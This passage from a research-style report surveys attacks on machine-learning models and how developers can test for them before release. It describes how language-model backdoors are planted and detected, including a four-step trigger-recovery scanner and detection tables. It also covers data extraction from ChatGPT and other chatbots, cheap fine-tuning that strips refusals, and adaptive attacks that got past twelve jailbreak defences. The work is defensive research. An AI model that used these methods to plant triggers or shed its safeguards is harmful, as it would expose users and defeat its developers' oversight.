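The attack did less damage to more accurate classifiers. On ImageNet-1k, the correlation between a classifier's original accuracy and the accuracy it lost was −0.491. At an ε of 0.1, a CIFAR-10 ResNet-20 lost 49.1 percentage points, while ResNet-1202, a much deeper network of the same type, lost 16.1. The researchers also tested an attacker who didn't have the target's weights and calculated the changes on a separate ResNet-18. Under this attack, the targets generally lost less than 5 points at an ε of 0.01.

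These results don't show that accurate classifiers are robust, because FGSM is a weak attack. It calculates the gradient once and takes one step of size ε. Suppose the loss rises until the change to the input reaches 0.04 and then falls. With an ε of 0.1, FGSM would step past the peak, while an attack that took steps of 0.01 and recalculated the gradient each time would stop near it. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a study of image classifiers, found that a much stronger test called AutoAttack reduced accuracy below 10% for nearly all models without special robustness training.

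AutoAttack is the standard test in *RobustBench* (2020), a public benchmark for robust image classifiers. It combines several attacks, some of which use the model's weights and others only its outputs. A classifier gets credit for a picture only if all of them fail. According to *RobustBench*, a large study using AutoAttack found almost all defences less robust than their original papers claimed. Because a developer could tune a defence to resist these particular attacks, the benchmark's maintainers also invite results from adaptive attacks, which researchers design against one defence. The benchmark's entry rules exclude defences that only make gradients useless to an attacker.

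*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that the benchmark's default changes to images (ε = 8/255, or about 0.03) are unrealistically large. Even simple detectors spotted nearly all of the altered images. The criticism is fair if the benchmark is meant to predict how often attacks succeed against a system that screens its inputs, but many classifiers don't, and an attacker who knew about the screening could try to evade it too.

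### Scanning language models

Neural Cleanse can search class by class because an image classifier has few classes. A language model may have a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, which allows more than 10²² five-token triggers. Reese and colleagues report that searching for triggers was arguably the most successful approach in their programme, but they still consider large language models an unsolved problem.

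Bullwinkel and colleagues, a team at Microsoft, narrowed the search by using data extraction as a defence. They found that backdoored models memorize the poisoned training examples especially well, so a model may reveal its own trigger. Their scanner needs the weights and works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the formatting that normally precedes a user's message, and collects 510 outputs with different sampling settings.
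2. It finds strings that recur in many of the outputs.
3. It puts pieces of these strings in front of a few prompts and looks for three signs of a trigger. The model largely ignores the trigger while processing the rest of the prompt, its output becomes more predictable, and the output differs from its usual answer.
4. It adds each of the ten best candidates to 24 unrelated questions, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water. If the answers become nearly identical, it reports a backdoor.

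The scanner doesn't have to recover the whole trigger, because part of it is often enough to activate the backdoor. In the smallest model the team tested, a single token of the trigger did so about half the time.

The researchers tested 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. They planted 45 of the backdoors themselves. In 41 of the models, the trigger produced the same hostile sentence whatever the user asked, and the scanner caught 36 of these (87.8%). In two of the five it missed, the trigger was not among the recurring strings it had selected. In the other three, it picked out part of the hostile sentence instead of the trigger.

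The other six models wrote insecure code when given the trigger. The scanner detected five of them, but for these models the researchers replaced its last step with a check for security flaws in code. A user would therefore need some idea of what kinds of harmful behaviour to check for, even though the first three steps don't require this.

The team also ran two earlier detectors on many of the same models. BAIT tries to reconstruct the response the attacker planted. ICLScan, which needs only API access, puts examples of a dummy backdoor in the prompt and checks how readily the model adopts it. The table shows detection rates for the fixed-sentence backdoors.

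| Original model | Backdoored versions | BAIT | ICLScan | Bullwinkel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 6 | unfinished after 24 hours | 66.7% | 83.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 42.8% | 0% | 66.7% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92.3% | 33.3% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12 | 76.9% | 41.6% | 83.3% |

Small differences between BAIT and the new scanner mean little. BAIT's rates don't fit the number of models, since no whole number out of 12 gives 92.3%. The 41 fixed-sentence models also provide less evidence than 41 independent models would, because they all had the same trigger and came from only seven original models.

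### How far to trust a low false-alarm rate

The scanner flagged none of 13 clean models, although it came close with a Llama 2 model. The phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made that model give unusually similar answers to different questions. Thirteen models are too few to establish a low false-positive rate. Even a detector with a false-positive rate of 20.9%, as Neural Cleanse had on CIFAR-10, would have about a 5% chance of flagging none of them. If the scanner's false-positive rate were 5%, then in a set of 1,000 models, 10 of them backdoored, it would catch about nine backdoored models and wrongly flag about 50 clean ones.

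The scanner may also fail on other kinds of backdoor. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) states that the scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed response, and recommends using it alongside other safeguards. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a backdoor that responds to a user's obsession with a fictional franchise. Only one of 512 freely generated outputs was related to it. That experiment did not run the full scanner, but the scanner can't find a trigger that never appears in the model's outputs.

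An outsider with only API access can't use this scanner. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) tested six fine-tuned open-weight models using only their text output. Feeding each answer back to the model as the next input found triggers in 2.16% of iterations, and repeating the same prompt found them in 0.83%. In one of the six models, neither method found a trigger. On clean models, the first method raised 2 false alarms in 1,185 iterations and the second raised none in 1,200. At the first method's rate, a clean model would have about a 29% chance of triggering at least one false alarm over 200 independent iterations.

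Training settings can cause false alarms too. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a detector that looks for traces of a backdoor in a model's weights. It initially flagged two of six clean models because the researchers had trained those two with a quarter of the usual learning rate. They had first measured the false-positive rate only on models trained in one way. After they adjusted for the overall size of the weight changes, the detector flagged none of the six and still caught all 50 backdoored models in that test. Developers train public models in many different ways, so a detector needs testing on clean models from many sources before it is used to screen a repository.

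## Which weaknesses last through new models, fixes and defences

Zhang and colleagues also compared older and newer classifiers in SecurityNet, using the public models trained on ImageNet-1k. Model stealing generally worked less well on the newer ones, while membership inference worked neither better nor worse.

The drop in the accuracy of stolen copies may have more to do with the targets' accuracy than with their age. Newer architectures tend to be more accurate, and on this dataset more accurate targets gave less accurate copies. Suppose that, whatever the year, a target with 70% accuracy yields a copy with 45%, and a target with 80% yields a copy with 30%. If three-quarters of the 2015 classifiers but only a quarter of the 2021 classifiers have 70% accuracy, and the rest have 80%, the average accuracy of the copies falls from about 41% to 34%, although age has no effect. Zhang and colleagues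 suggest accuracy as the cause, but they do not report comparing old and new architectures with equal accuracy.

The trend also describes only one fixed attack, but a thief can switch to newer surrogates as they appear. When Oliynyk and colleagues used pre-trained surrogates and real pictures, the most accurate target was the easiest to copy, so a better-equipped thief might find newer classifiers no harder to copy.

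The years also refer to the architectures rather than the trained weights, and they end in 2022. The comparison therefore cannot show the effect of newer training methods or later architectures.

The lack of a trend in the membership inference results is weak evidence that the risk has stayed the same, because the attack did little better than guessing on both old and new classifiers. Its AUC was generally below 0.6 on ImageNet-1k, so a trend would have been hard to detect. A stronger attack such as LiRA might reveal one.

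Language models may come to memorize more of their training data. Nasr and colleagues point out that a small model trained for longer can match a larger one and costs less to run. In their example, a LLaMA-2 model with 7 billion parameters, trained on 2 trillion tokens, outperformed a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 1 trillion. Good text is limited, so developers who train this way may have to repeat the same text several times. When Nasr and colleagues attacked models trained on repeated data, they extracted a larger share of that data when it had been repeated more times.

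### What companies changed after researchers reported flaws

Carlini and colleagues recovered the last layer of OpenAI's models by combining log probabilities with logit bias, a setting that lets callers raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens. They notified the affected companies in December 2023. They report that Google changed its API after the usual 90-day waiting period and that OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. Both companies restricted the use of logit bias together with log probabilities.

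The change made the attack more expensive but still possible. Carlini and colleagues estimate that the attack costs ten times as much when callers can't use both features together, which would have raised the cost of finding the hidden size of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct from about $200 to about $2,000. Anthropic had never offered logit bias, so its models were not vulnerable to this attack.

Some honest customers lost a useful feature. In *Logit_bias does not work now*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user reported that since 3 March logit bias still affected which tokens the model chose but no longer changed the log probabilities it returned. The user had relied on the old behaviour to track particular tokens. Carlini and colleagues also proposed less disruptive fixes, such as adding false dimensions to the last layer. In their demonstration, this made GPT-2 Small appear to have a hidden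 size of 1,024 instead of 768.

OpenAI has since offered even less information with at least one model. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), GPT-6 Astra launched in September 2026 without log probabilities or the option to change the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its tokens. Carlini and colleagues had warned that temperature settings might also leak the same scores. OpenAI gives no security reason for either omission, so it may have had other motives. Outside auditors also lose the log probabilities they need to calculate extraction probabilities.

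In July 2023, Nasr and colleagues found that certain inputs made ChatGPT output text it had memorized. They reported the flaw on 30 August and waited 90 days before publishing. By the time their paper came out in November, OpenAI was filtering such inputs, according to Dropbox's *Bye Bye Bye*. Such a filter leaves the memorized text in the model's weights, so another method might still extract it.

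That method might not have lasted long anyway, since it did not work on any other production model that Nasr and colleagues tried. But the underlying weakness remained. In 2025, Ahmed and colleagues used different methods to extract passages of books from the chatbots of four companies, including OpenAI.

### Weights that people have already downloaded

A company that hosts a model can withdraw it or change what every customer sees on the same day. OpenAI has since retired ada and babbage, so their recovered weights are of little use to an attacker.

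The developer of a public model can publish a corrected version and ask people to switch, but an attacker can keep the old file. Output filters do not help either, because the person running the model decides whether to use them. Nasr and colleagues estimate that the largest GPT-Neo model can produce nearly a gigabyte of its training data, which takes up about 10% of the model's capacity. That text remains in every copy already downloaded.

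Developers can therefore protect a public model only before release. The main options are to clean the training data, limit what the model can learn from any one example, or train the model to withhold what it has memorized.

### Removing duplicates

Deduplication, which removes repeated text from the training data, should reduce memorization because models memorize repeated text far more readily. Pythia's developers released versions of their models trained with and without deduplication, and Nasr and colleagues attacked both.

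| Pythia model | Share of output in matching runs | Distinct strings found | Predicted minimum with more output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion, original data | 0.453% | 811,384 | 4,366,732 |
| 1.4 billion, deduplicated | 0.578% | 837,582 | 4,147,688 |
| 6.9 billion, original data | 0.548% | 1,281,172 | 6,762,021 |
| 6.9 billion, deduplicated | 0.596% | 1,313,758 | 6,761,831 |

The deduplicated models produced memorized text slightly more often, and they produced more distinct memorized strings. Nasr and colleagues conclude that deduplication slightly reduced the total amount an attacker could extract, but they base this on the predicted totals in the last column, which fell by 5% for the smaller model and by only 190 strings for the larger one. For GPT-Neo, a prediction from the same amount of output was too low by a factor of more than eight, so these small differences are weak evidence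 of a reduction.

These results do not refute the studies that found a benefit from removing duplicates. Nasr and colleagues blame the way duplicates were removed, which was too coarse. If a thousand different web pages contain the same software licence, for example, deleting duplicate pages leaves all thousand copies of the licence in place.

Training longer on the remaining text could also cancel the benefit of deduplication. If deduplication shrinks a collection from 300 billion tokens to 200 billion and the developer still trains on 300 billion, the model trains on each remaining text one and a half times on average. Rare passages may then become easier to extract even as the most repeated ones become harder, a shift that a count of all memorized strings would not show.

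The Hubble experiment is better evidence on the value of removing copies. In it, membership attacks easily identified texts inserted 64 times but barely identified those inserted once. Reducing 64 copies of a biography to one should therefore protect the person it describes, even if the model's overall extraction rate hardly changed. But finding every copy is difficult, particularly when the wording varies.

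### Differential privacy

Deduplication makes no promise about any particular text, whereas differential privacy sets a mathematical limit on how much one example can affect the trained model. Zhou and colleagues give the standard definition. A randomized training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one example and any set S of possible results,

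Pr[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) in S] + δ

Here "results" means trained models. Let D contain a certain person's record and D′ lack it, and let S be all the models that would lead an attacker to declare the record a member. The probability on the left is then the attack's true-positive rate, and the one on the right is its false-positive rate. So for any attack, including ones that nobody has invented yet,

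true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ

The next table shows the highest possible true-positive rate when δ is small enough to ignore.

| ε | At 0.1% false positives | At 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 0.74% | 7.4% |
| 4 | 5.5% | 55% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 99.97% |

For an ε of 8, the formula gives more than 100%, so the values in the table come from applying the definition to the attacker's "non-member" verdicts. With an ε of 2, no attack could find as large a share of members as EZ-MIA did in the fully fine-tuned GPT-2 models. With an ε of 8, the guarantee rules out almost nothing. Real attacks may find far fewer members than these limits allow, so a large ε does not prove that a model leaks.

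The usual private training method limits the length of each example's gradient and then adds random noise. If the maximum length is 1, an unusual record whose gradient has length 10 loses nine-tenths of its influence on that step, and the noise hides much of what remains. But the noise also obscures patterns the model is supposed to learn. Zhou and colleagues report that private fine-tuning can approach the performance of ordinary fine-tuning on several tasks when developers use large batches and train only a few of the weights. None of the three private training methods in their review had been demonstrated on a model with at least 7 billion parameters.

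Google went further with VaultGemma, an open-weight model with 1 billion parameters released in September 2025, by using differential privacy throughout pre-training. Google reported an ε of at most 2 and a δ of about 10⁻¹⁰. When it gave the model the first 50 tokens of training passages, it detected no memorization of the next 50. However, the protection made the model less useful, and Google judged it comparable to models trained without differential privacy five years earlier.

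VaultGemma's differential privacy guarantee covers each sequence of 1,024 tokens rather than each person. If four sequences contain the same private detail, the guarantee for that detail weakens to roughly an ε of 8. Differential privacy therefore works best when the training data is well deduplicated.

However, combining private training with deduplication or output filters can create other leaks. Zhou and colleagues cite work by Debenedetti and colleagues showing that these additions can invalidate a privacy guarantee proved for the model alone. For example, a filter might block any output found in the training data. If an attacker gets the model to repeat a sentence and sees the filter block it, the attacker learns that the sentence was in the data, no matter how privately the developer trained the model.

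### Training a model to refuse

Developers also train chatbots to decline some requests, including requests for memorized text. This training makes a model less likely to begin a memorized passage, but may have little effect on how well it can continue one. Suppose a base model begins a certain passage in half of its replies and completes it 60% of the time once it has begun, so that it reproduces the passage in 30% of replies. If refusal training reduces the chance of beginning to 0.01% and leaves the completion rate unchanged, the passage appears in 0.006% of replies. An attacker who finds another way to get the passage started still has a 60% chance of obtaining the rest.

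The evidence from ChatGPT fits this explanation. When prompted normally, ChatGPT rarely completed passages it had already output under attack, while the related instruct model usually did. Nasr and colleagues conclude that the text remained in both models after their later training. They note that a model can take several passes through new data to forget what it memorized, and that fine-tuning is usually much shorter than pre-training.

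More fine-tuning can also remove the refusals. Zhou and colleagues describe an experiment in which Qi and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to make GPT-3.5 Turbo comply with harmful requests. It took ten training examples and cost less than $0.20. Even fine-tuning on harmless data weakened the model's refusals. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* found that fine-tuning could also bring out memorized passages from copyrighted books. A company can screen the data that customers upload for fine-tuning, but not the data people use to fine-tune downloaded weights. Zhou and colleagues also cite an attack that disguised harmful examples well enough to pass such screening.

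Many defences against harmful requests have also looked stronger in their developers' tests than in later ones. Zhou and colleagues describe a study in which Nasr and others used attacks designed for each defence and got past all twelve they tried. Most of the original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Of the 20 defences of this general kind in the review, only five had been fully tested against attackers who adapted to them.

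Separate filters around a hosted model have done better in at least one case. In more than 3,000 estimated hours of testing, nobody found a single method that reliably defeated Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which check both requests and replies. An improved version increased refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model. This approach cannot protect a public model, because anyone with the weights can run it without the filters.

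### Which attacks researchers have tried on real services

A November 2026 review by Zhou and colleagues lists 25 classes of attack on hosted language models. For 22 of them, at least one representative study included a production service. The three exceptions are membership inference, leakage from the document stores that some applications search, and watermark stealing, in which an attacker learns to forge or remove the hidden pattern that marks a model's text.

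Outsiders can rarely check whether membership inference has worked on a commercial model, so its absence from the list of attacks tried on real services is weak evidence that those services are safe. Zhou and colleagues consider fine-tuning data more exposed than pre-training data because fine-tuning datasets are small and often contain many duplicates.

A production test also does not mean that the attack is still a serious threat. Parameter recovery counts as tested, although OpenAI and Google have since restricted the features it used. Imitation counts too, although Zhou and colleagues cite a study by Gudibande and colleagues in which the copies mostly learned the target's style and little of its knowledge or ability. The class for poisoned data and backdoors covers several kinds of experiment. One showed that attackers could poison training data by buying expired web addresses listed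 in datasets and putting their own content there, but it did not find a backdoor in a commercial model. Another study in the class is more direct evidence of persistence, because backdoors that researchers had planted survived standard safety training.

Researchers have tested defences less realistically than attacks. Of the 70 attack and measurement studies in the review, 45 (64%) included a production service, compared with 15 of the 50 defences (30%). Researchers had tested most of the defences only on open-weight models they ran themselves. It is largely unknown how well these defences would work on a commercial service.

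Some weaknesses also come from the service and would not show up in any test of the weights. To save computing time, many services store the results of processing a prompt and reuse them when another prompt begins the same way. The faster reply can reveal that someone has recently sent similar text. According to Zhou and colleagues, Gu and colleagues audited 17 API providers in late 2024 and found that seven shared these stored results between customers. A company that replaced its model with a safer one would still have this problem.

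### The evidence for each attack

The ratings in the last column refer to the evidence in the second column, and not to the harm the attack can do.

| Attack | Evidence on whether it lasts | Models | Access | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying an image classifier | One fixed attack worked less well on newer architectures | ImageNet-1k classifiers with architectures up to 2022 | Posteriors | Weak, because accuracy may explain the trend |
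| Recovering a layer of weights | API changes made the known method more expensive | OpenAI and Google models, 2024 | Log probabilities and logit bias | Strong for this method only |
| Imitating a language model | Developers reported large campaigns in 2026 | Claude and other commercial models | Text from an API | Moderate, because the records are private and the copiers' gains unknown |
| Membership inference on classifiers | No change with the year of the architecture | ImageNet-1k classifiers with architectures up to 2022 | Posteriors | Weak, because the attack was close to guessing throughout |
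| Membership inference on fine-tuned language models | One attack worked on both older and newer models | GPT-2 and Llama 2 | Token probabilities from the original and fine-tuned models | Moderate, from laboratory tests only |
| Data extraction from public models | Memorized text appeared in every model family tested, and no fix can reach downloaded copies | GPT-2 to Llama 3.1 | Weights | Strong, though amounts vary greatly by model and text |
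| Data extraction from chatbots | OpenAI blocked one method in 2023, and others worked in 2025 | ChatGPT, then chatbots from four companies | Text from an API | Strong up to 2025 |
| Backdoors | Planted backdoors survived standard safety training | Language models that researchers had backdoored | Control of some training data, then inputs with the trigger | Moderate, because nobody knows how common backdoors are in public models |
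| Adversarial inputs | A strong test in 2025 still defeated nearly all classifiers without special training | Public image classifiers | Weights and outputs | Strong for ordinary classifiers |

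## Using the results to decide whether and how to release a model

Zhang and colleagues advise researchers to try new attacks and defences on at least a few public models. They set no rule for when a developer should release a model. A developer can still use such tests, but has to work out what outsiders will be able to see, which attacks that makes possible, whom those attacks would harm, and whether anyone could stop them after release.

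### Four levels of access

A developer can publish the weights, offer an API that returns probabilities, offer an API that returns only text or labels, or keep the model in-house.

| Option | Attacks that become possible | What the developer can still change | Useful tests beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Membership inference, data extraction and reconstruction without query limits; adversarial inputs calculated from gradients; fine-tuning that removes refusals | Nothing in copies already downloaded | The strongest privacy attacks, run on the weights without filters, before and after further fine-tuning |
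| API with probabilities | Model stealing; membership inference nearly as strong as with the weights; data extraction through prompts | The model, its outputs, its filters and the query budget | The same privacy attacks using only what the API returns; a trial theft within the query budget |
| API with text or labels only | Model stealing with less information per query; weaker membership inference; data extraction through prompts | The same as above | Label-only attacks; repeated sampling; attempts to get past the filters |
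| No release | Attacks by employees, or by anyone who steals the weights | The model and who can use it | Attacks using the access that employees have |

The table omits backdoors because they are a risk under every option. Even a model used only internally can misbehave if an attacker gets a backdoor's trigger into one of its inputs. Developers who started from someone else's weights or trained on text from the open web therefore have a reason to scan for backdoors whichever option they choose.

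An API owner can stop an ongoing attack but can't recover data that has already leaked. If someone has extracted a phone number, withdrawing the model the next day protects only the people whose details haven't yet been extracted.

*Beyond Indistinguishability* (Liu, Evans and Xiong, 2026) reports that commercial APIs reveal up to 20 token probabilities at each position for GPT-4 and Gemini, five for Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, and none for GPT-5 or Claude. It also shows that a language model's resistance to membership inference isn't evidence that it is safe from data extraction. Membership inference depends on how much training raised the probability of a text, while extraction depends on how high the probability is afterwards. If training raises a sentence's probability from 10⁻³⁰ to 10⁻²⁰, the membership signal is strong, but the model will almost never produce the sentence. If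 training raises another sentence's probability from 30% to 40%, the signal is weak, but the sentence appears in two out of five replies.

One proposal measures extraction risk by the number of queries an attacker needs. A model is (l, b)-inextractable if any attacker who uses the API would need at least 2ᵇ queries on average to obtain a protected run of l tokens. When b is 20, that is about a million queries. The owner of an API can compare this number with the API's query limit and decide whether the margin is large enough. Downloaded weights have no such limit, and someone who ran them at 1,000 attempts a second would make a million attempts in about 17 minutes.

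### Why stealing matters only to owners of APIs

A developer who has decided to publish a model's weights can skip the model-stealing tests and spend the time on privacy tests. Stealing produces an imperfect copy of a private model, but anyone can download a perfect copy once the weights are public. The owner may still use a licence to restrict what people do with the weights, but surrogate accuracy doesn't affect those restrictions.

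The owner of an API needs to know whether a competitor could copy the model for much less than it would cost to build one. At a hypothetical price of $0.002 per picture, sending 45,000 pictures, the largest number that Oliynyk and colleagues tried, would cost $90. If the owner had spent $50,000 collecting and labelling the training data, a competitor might accept a copy that was a few points less accurate.

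To find out how good the copy would be, the owner should try to steal the model using a pre-trained surrogate and pictures that a competitor could realistically collect. A weak attack, such as the one on SecurityNet's models, could make the classifier seem much harder to copy than it is. The owner can then repeat the trial with the model returning only labels instead of probabilities. If the copy is almost as good, as happened with the traffic-sign classifier, hiding the probabilities would inconvenience honest customers for little benefit.

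### An invented case: a classifier trained on hospital scans

Suppose a group of hospitals downloads a public image classifier and fine-tunes it to recognise several conditions in scans. The training data come from 10,000 patients, 100 of whom have a rare condition. The hospitals want doctors elsewhere to use the classifier and must decide how to offer it. All numbers in this example are invented.

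The hospitals first need to consider what an attacker could learn. To use membership inference, an attacker must already have a patient's scan, and anyone with a scan can get a likely diagnosis from the classifier itself. If the attacker also learns that the scan was in the training data, they know that the patient attended one of these hospitals and that the doctors there probably confirmed the condition. An attacker trying to reconstruct training pictures doesn't need a scan, so the hospitals should test for that too, and check whether the results resemble a particular patient's scan or just a typical one. They don't need the text extraction tests because the classifier produces no text, but those tests would be among the most important for a model that wrote medical reports.

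The hospitals must prepare the membership test before training. They set aside another 10,000 patients, again including 100 with the rare condition, to serve as non-members. These patients should come from the same hospitals, scanners and years as the members, or an attack might succeed just by recognising the scanner. All of a patient's scans must go into the same group, since two scans of one person can look very similar.

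For the same reason, the hospitals should count patients rather than scans. An attacker with five scans of one person can combine the evidence. If each scan gave a likelihood ratio of 3 and the scans were independent, the combined ratio would be 3⁵, or 243. Scans of the same person are not independent, so the real gain would be smaller, but scoring each scan separately would not measure it.

The hospitals then run LiRA, training each reference model on a random half of the 20,000 patients. Fine-tuning takes far less computation than training from scratch, so the hospitals may be able to train many reference models. They repeat the test with weaker access, using a label-only attack for the last row. The table shows the share of members that each attack finds at a false-positive rate of 1%, measured separately for each group of patients.

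| What the attacker sees | All 10,000 patients | 9,900 patients with common conditions | 100 patients with the rare condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 2.3% | 1.7% | 64% |
| Posteriors | 2.1% | 1.5% | 60% |
| Labels only | 1.1% | 1.1% | 4% |

Anyone who can see the posteriors can identify 60 of the 100 patients with the rare condition, even though the averages in the first column look reassuring compared with the 1% an attacker would find by guessing. A result like this is plausible because the model has so few examples of the class that each one strongly influences what it learns, as with SecurityNet's bird classifiers.

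The attack would also be right more often when it flags these patients as members of the training set. Suppose the attacker has scans of 400 people with the rare condition, including the 100 members. The attack flags 60 members and about 3 of the 300 others, so about 95% of the people it flags are members. If the attacker instead tests 100,000 people with common conditions, including the 9,900 members, the attack flags about 149 members and 901 others, so only 14% of those flagged are members.

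The results for small groups are uncertain, however. With 100 non-members, the hospitals can't confirm a false-positive rate of 1%, because even if the attack flagged none of them, the true rate could be as high as about 3%. The reference models help because each patient is missing from about half of them, which lets the hospitals see how that patient's score varies when the patient is not in the training data. The hospitals can also estimate each patient's risk separately, in case a few patients with common conditions are exposed as well.

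Different results would support different decisions:

| Result | Option it supports |
|---|---|
| With the weights, no attack identifies any group or individual much better than chance, and reconstruction gives only typical scans | Publish the weights |
| Membership inference fails, but reconstruction works for an attacker with the weights and fails through the API | API with posteriors |
| Posteriors expose some patients, but labels do not | API with labels only |
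| Even labels expose some patients | No release until the hospitals have retrained the classifier |

With the invented results, the hospitals should not publish the weights. An API that returns the classifier's probabilities would expose nearly as many patients. A label-only API for approved hospitals, with a strict limit on queries, is easier to defend. But finding 4 patients out of 100 is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 10%, and doctors would lose the probabilities that tell them how confident the classifier is. The hospitals could instead remove the rare condition from the training data, or retrain with differential privacy, and then run the tests again.

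Good test results would be less reassuring if the hospitals published the weights than if they offered an API. Somebody could run an attack invented in 2030 on weights downloaded in 2026. A developer who had relied on the attacks available before LiRA, for example, would have badly underestimated the risk. The owner of an API can test the model against each new attack as it appears and change the service if necessary.

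### When European privacy law treats a model as anonymous

Europe's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), doesn't apply to anonymous information. In September 2024, the Irish privacy regulator asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which works to have the law applied consistently across Europe, whether a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), issued that December, concluded that such models are not always anonymous and that national regulators should judge each one individually. Some can never qualify, such as a model fine-tuned on recordings of one person to mimic their voice.

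For other models, the EDPB sets two conditions. The likelihood of extracting personal data directly from the model must be insignificant, and so must the likelihood of obtaining such data through queries, on purpose or by accident. Regulators should consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, taking into account cost, time, and developments in technology.

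The likelihood has to be insignificant for "any data subject", meaning any person in the training data. The invented hospitals therefore couldn't rely on their 2.1% average while most patients with the rare condition were exposed. The EDPB doesn't give a number for "insignificant" or set a membership inference score above which a model stops being anonymous. But it lists membership inference among the attacks to test for, along with attribute inference, model inversion, reconstruction, regurgitation and exfiltration.

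The EDPB says that regulators might reach different conclusions about a public model, which unknown people can attack by unknown methods, and one that only employees can use. It also says that measures applied to a model's outputs may make personal data harder to obtain through queries without making direct extraction any harder. Output filters therefore count for little if the developer plans to publish the weights.

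The developer has to document the evidence, including who tested the model, when, how thoroughly and with what results. The EDPB warns that passing a test is evidence of resistance only to the attacks tested. If a regulator can't confirm from the documents that the developer took effective measures, it may decide that the developer has not met the law's accountability requirements.

A developer may still be able to release a model that is not anonymous, but the GDPR then applies to the personal data in it. One possible legal basis is legitimate interest. The developer needs a lawful and specific purpose, must show that using the data is necessary for it, and must check that people's rights do not outweigh it. Organisations that deploy somebody else's model, such as a hospital that downloads a public one, also have duties. If the model contains personal data, the EDPB expects regulators to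 consider whether the organisation carried out appropriate checks that the developer had not used the data unlawfully.

### Whether the weights contain a copy

Copyright law raises a similar question about books, songs and pictures, and two European courts answered it differently in November 2025. In Munich, the music rights organisation GEMA sued OpenAI over song lyrics. Meese (2025) explains in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI* that the court ruled OpenAI had reproduced the lyrics in the legal sense both when its models memorized them and when the models output them to users. EU law allows copying for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections. The court accepted that this exception covers copying to prepare training data, but held that it does not cover the training itself.

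The finding depended on extraction. According to the case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*, the court was convinced that versions 4 and 4o of ChatGPT contained the lyrics in a reproducible form. *GEMA vs. OpenAI* (2025), a note by the law firm Osborne Clarke, reports that simple prompts were enough to extract essential parts of a text. Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* quotes a statement that the probabilities of the memorized tokens were "often close to 100%". Tests of extraction probability can therefore produce the kind of evidence that persuaded the court.

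The English case concerned Stable Diffusion, an image generator that Stability AI had trained partly on pictures from the agency Getty Images. Getty dropped two of its claims during the trial. Mondaq's *Getty Images vs. Stability AI* explains that Getty dropped the claim about copying during training because the evidence indicated that the training had taken place outside the UK. Getty dropped the claim about the model's outputs after Stability agreed to block the prompts in question. It still argued that the model was itself an "infringing copy" that Stability had imported into the UK.

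The High Court rejected this. The judge found that the model "does not store any of those Copyright Works" and that its weights are purely the product of patterns and features learned in training (quoted by the law firm Wiggin, 2025). The Munich court, by contrast, treated memorized lyrics in the weights as a reproduction, even before the model had output them.

The courts disagree less about the facts than these conclusions suggest. According to Burges Salmon, another law firm, Getty argued that Stable Diffusion was an infringing copy because of how Stability made it, and never claimed that the model stored copies of its pictures. So the English court didn't have to weigh extraction evidence like GEMA's. A claimant who could show that a model had memorized a particular work, as Llama 3.1 70B did with *Harry Potter*, might have a stronger case in England than Getty did.

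Both rulings face appeals. In December 2025, the High Court of Justice gave Getty permission to appeal in *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025) on the meaning of "infringing copy", which the judge called a novel and important point on which reasonable lawyers could differ. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* announced the hearing in 2026. The Munich case is pending at the city's Higher Regional Court. In *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, the legal commentator Wyczik argues that the Munich court stretched the meaning of "reproduction" by applying it to incidental memorization. Extraction tests can't settle that objection, because it concerns what the law should count as copying rather than what the weights contain.

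The outcomes could affect whether a developer publishes weights or offers an API. Paul, Weiss' *Getty Images v Stability AI* reports that the English judge decided that offering weights for download, together with their actual download in the UK, amounted to importing the model. If Getty wins its appeal, a developer that trained its model abroad could therefore be liable in the UK for publishing the weights. Keeping the model on foreign servers might avoid that claim, but not necessarily liability for outputs. Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* reports that an adviser to the EU's highest court has suggested Google could be liable when Gemini's responses infringe copyright.

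Cooper and colleagues argue that a US court could treat a model that has memorized a work as an infringing copy and order its destruction, as courts have done with bootleg DVDs. They add that fair use, which allows some copying without the owner's permission, may apply differently to weights that a developer shares with others. A destruction order would be hard to enforce against everyone who had already downloaded the weights.

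### Memorization figures in developers' reports

Many developers of leading models publish a memorization rate when they release a new model. Cooper and colleagues report that the standard measure is discoverable extraction. The rates are usually low, and companies facing copyright claims have used them to describe memorization as a rare bug.

A model with a low memorization rate can still have memorized a lot of text. Suppose a developer trains a model on 10 trillion tokens, divides them into 100-token passages and finds that the model can complete 0.01% of a random sample. There are 100 billion passages, so the model has probably memorized about 10 million of them. The rate doesn't show whether these are mostly software licences or include people's medical details.

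A developer also has to test the version of the model it releases. If it publishes the weights of a base model but reports results for a chatbot, it may be testing the wrong model, since a chatbot can do well on this test despite having memorized the text, as ChatGPT did.

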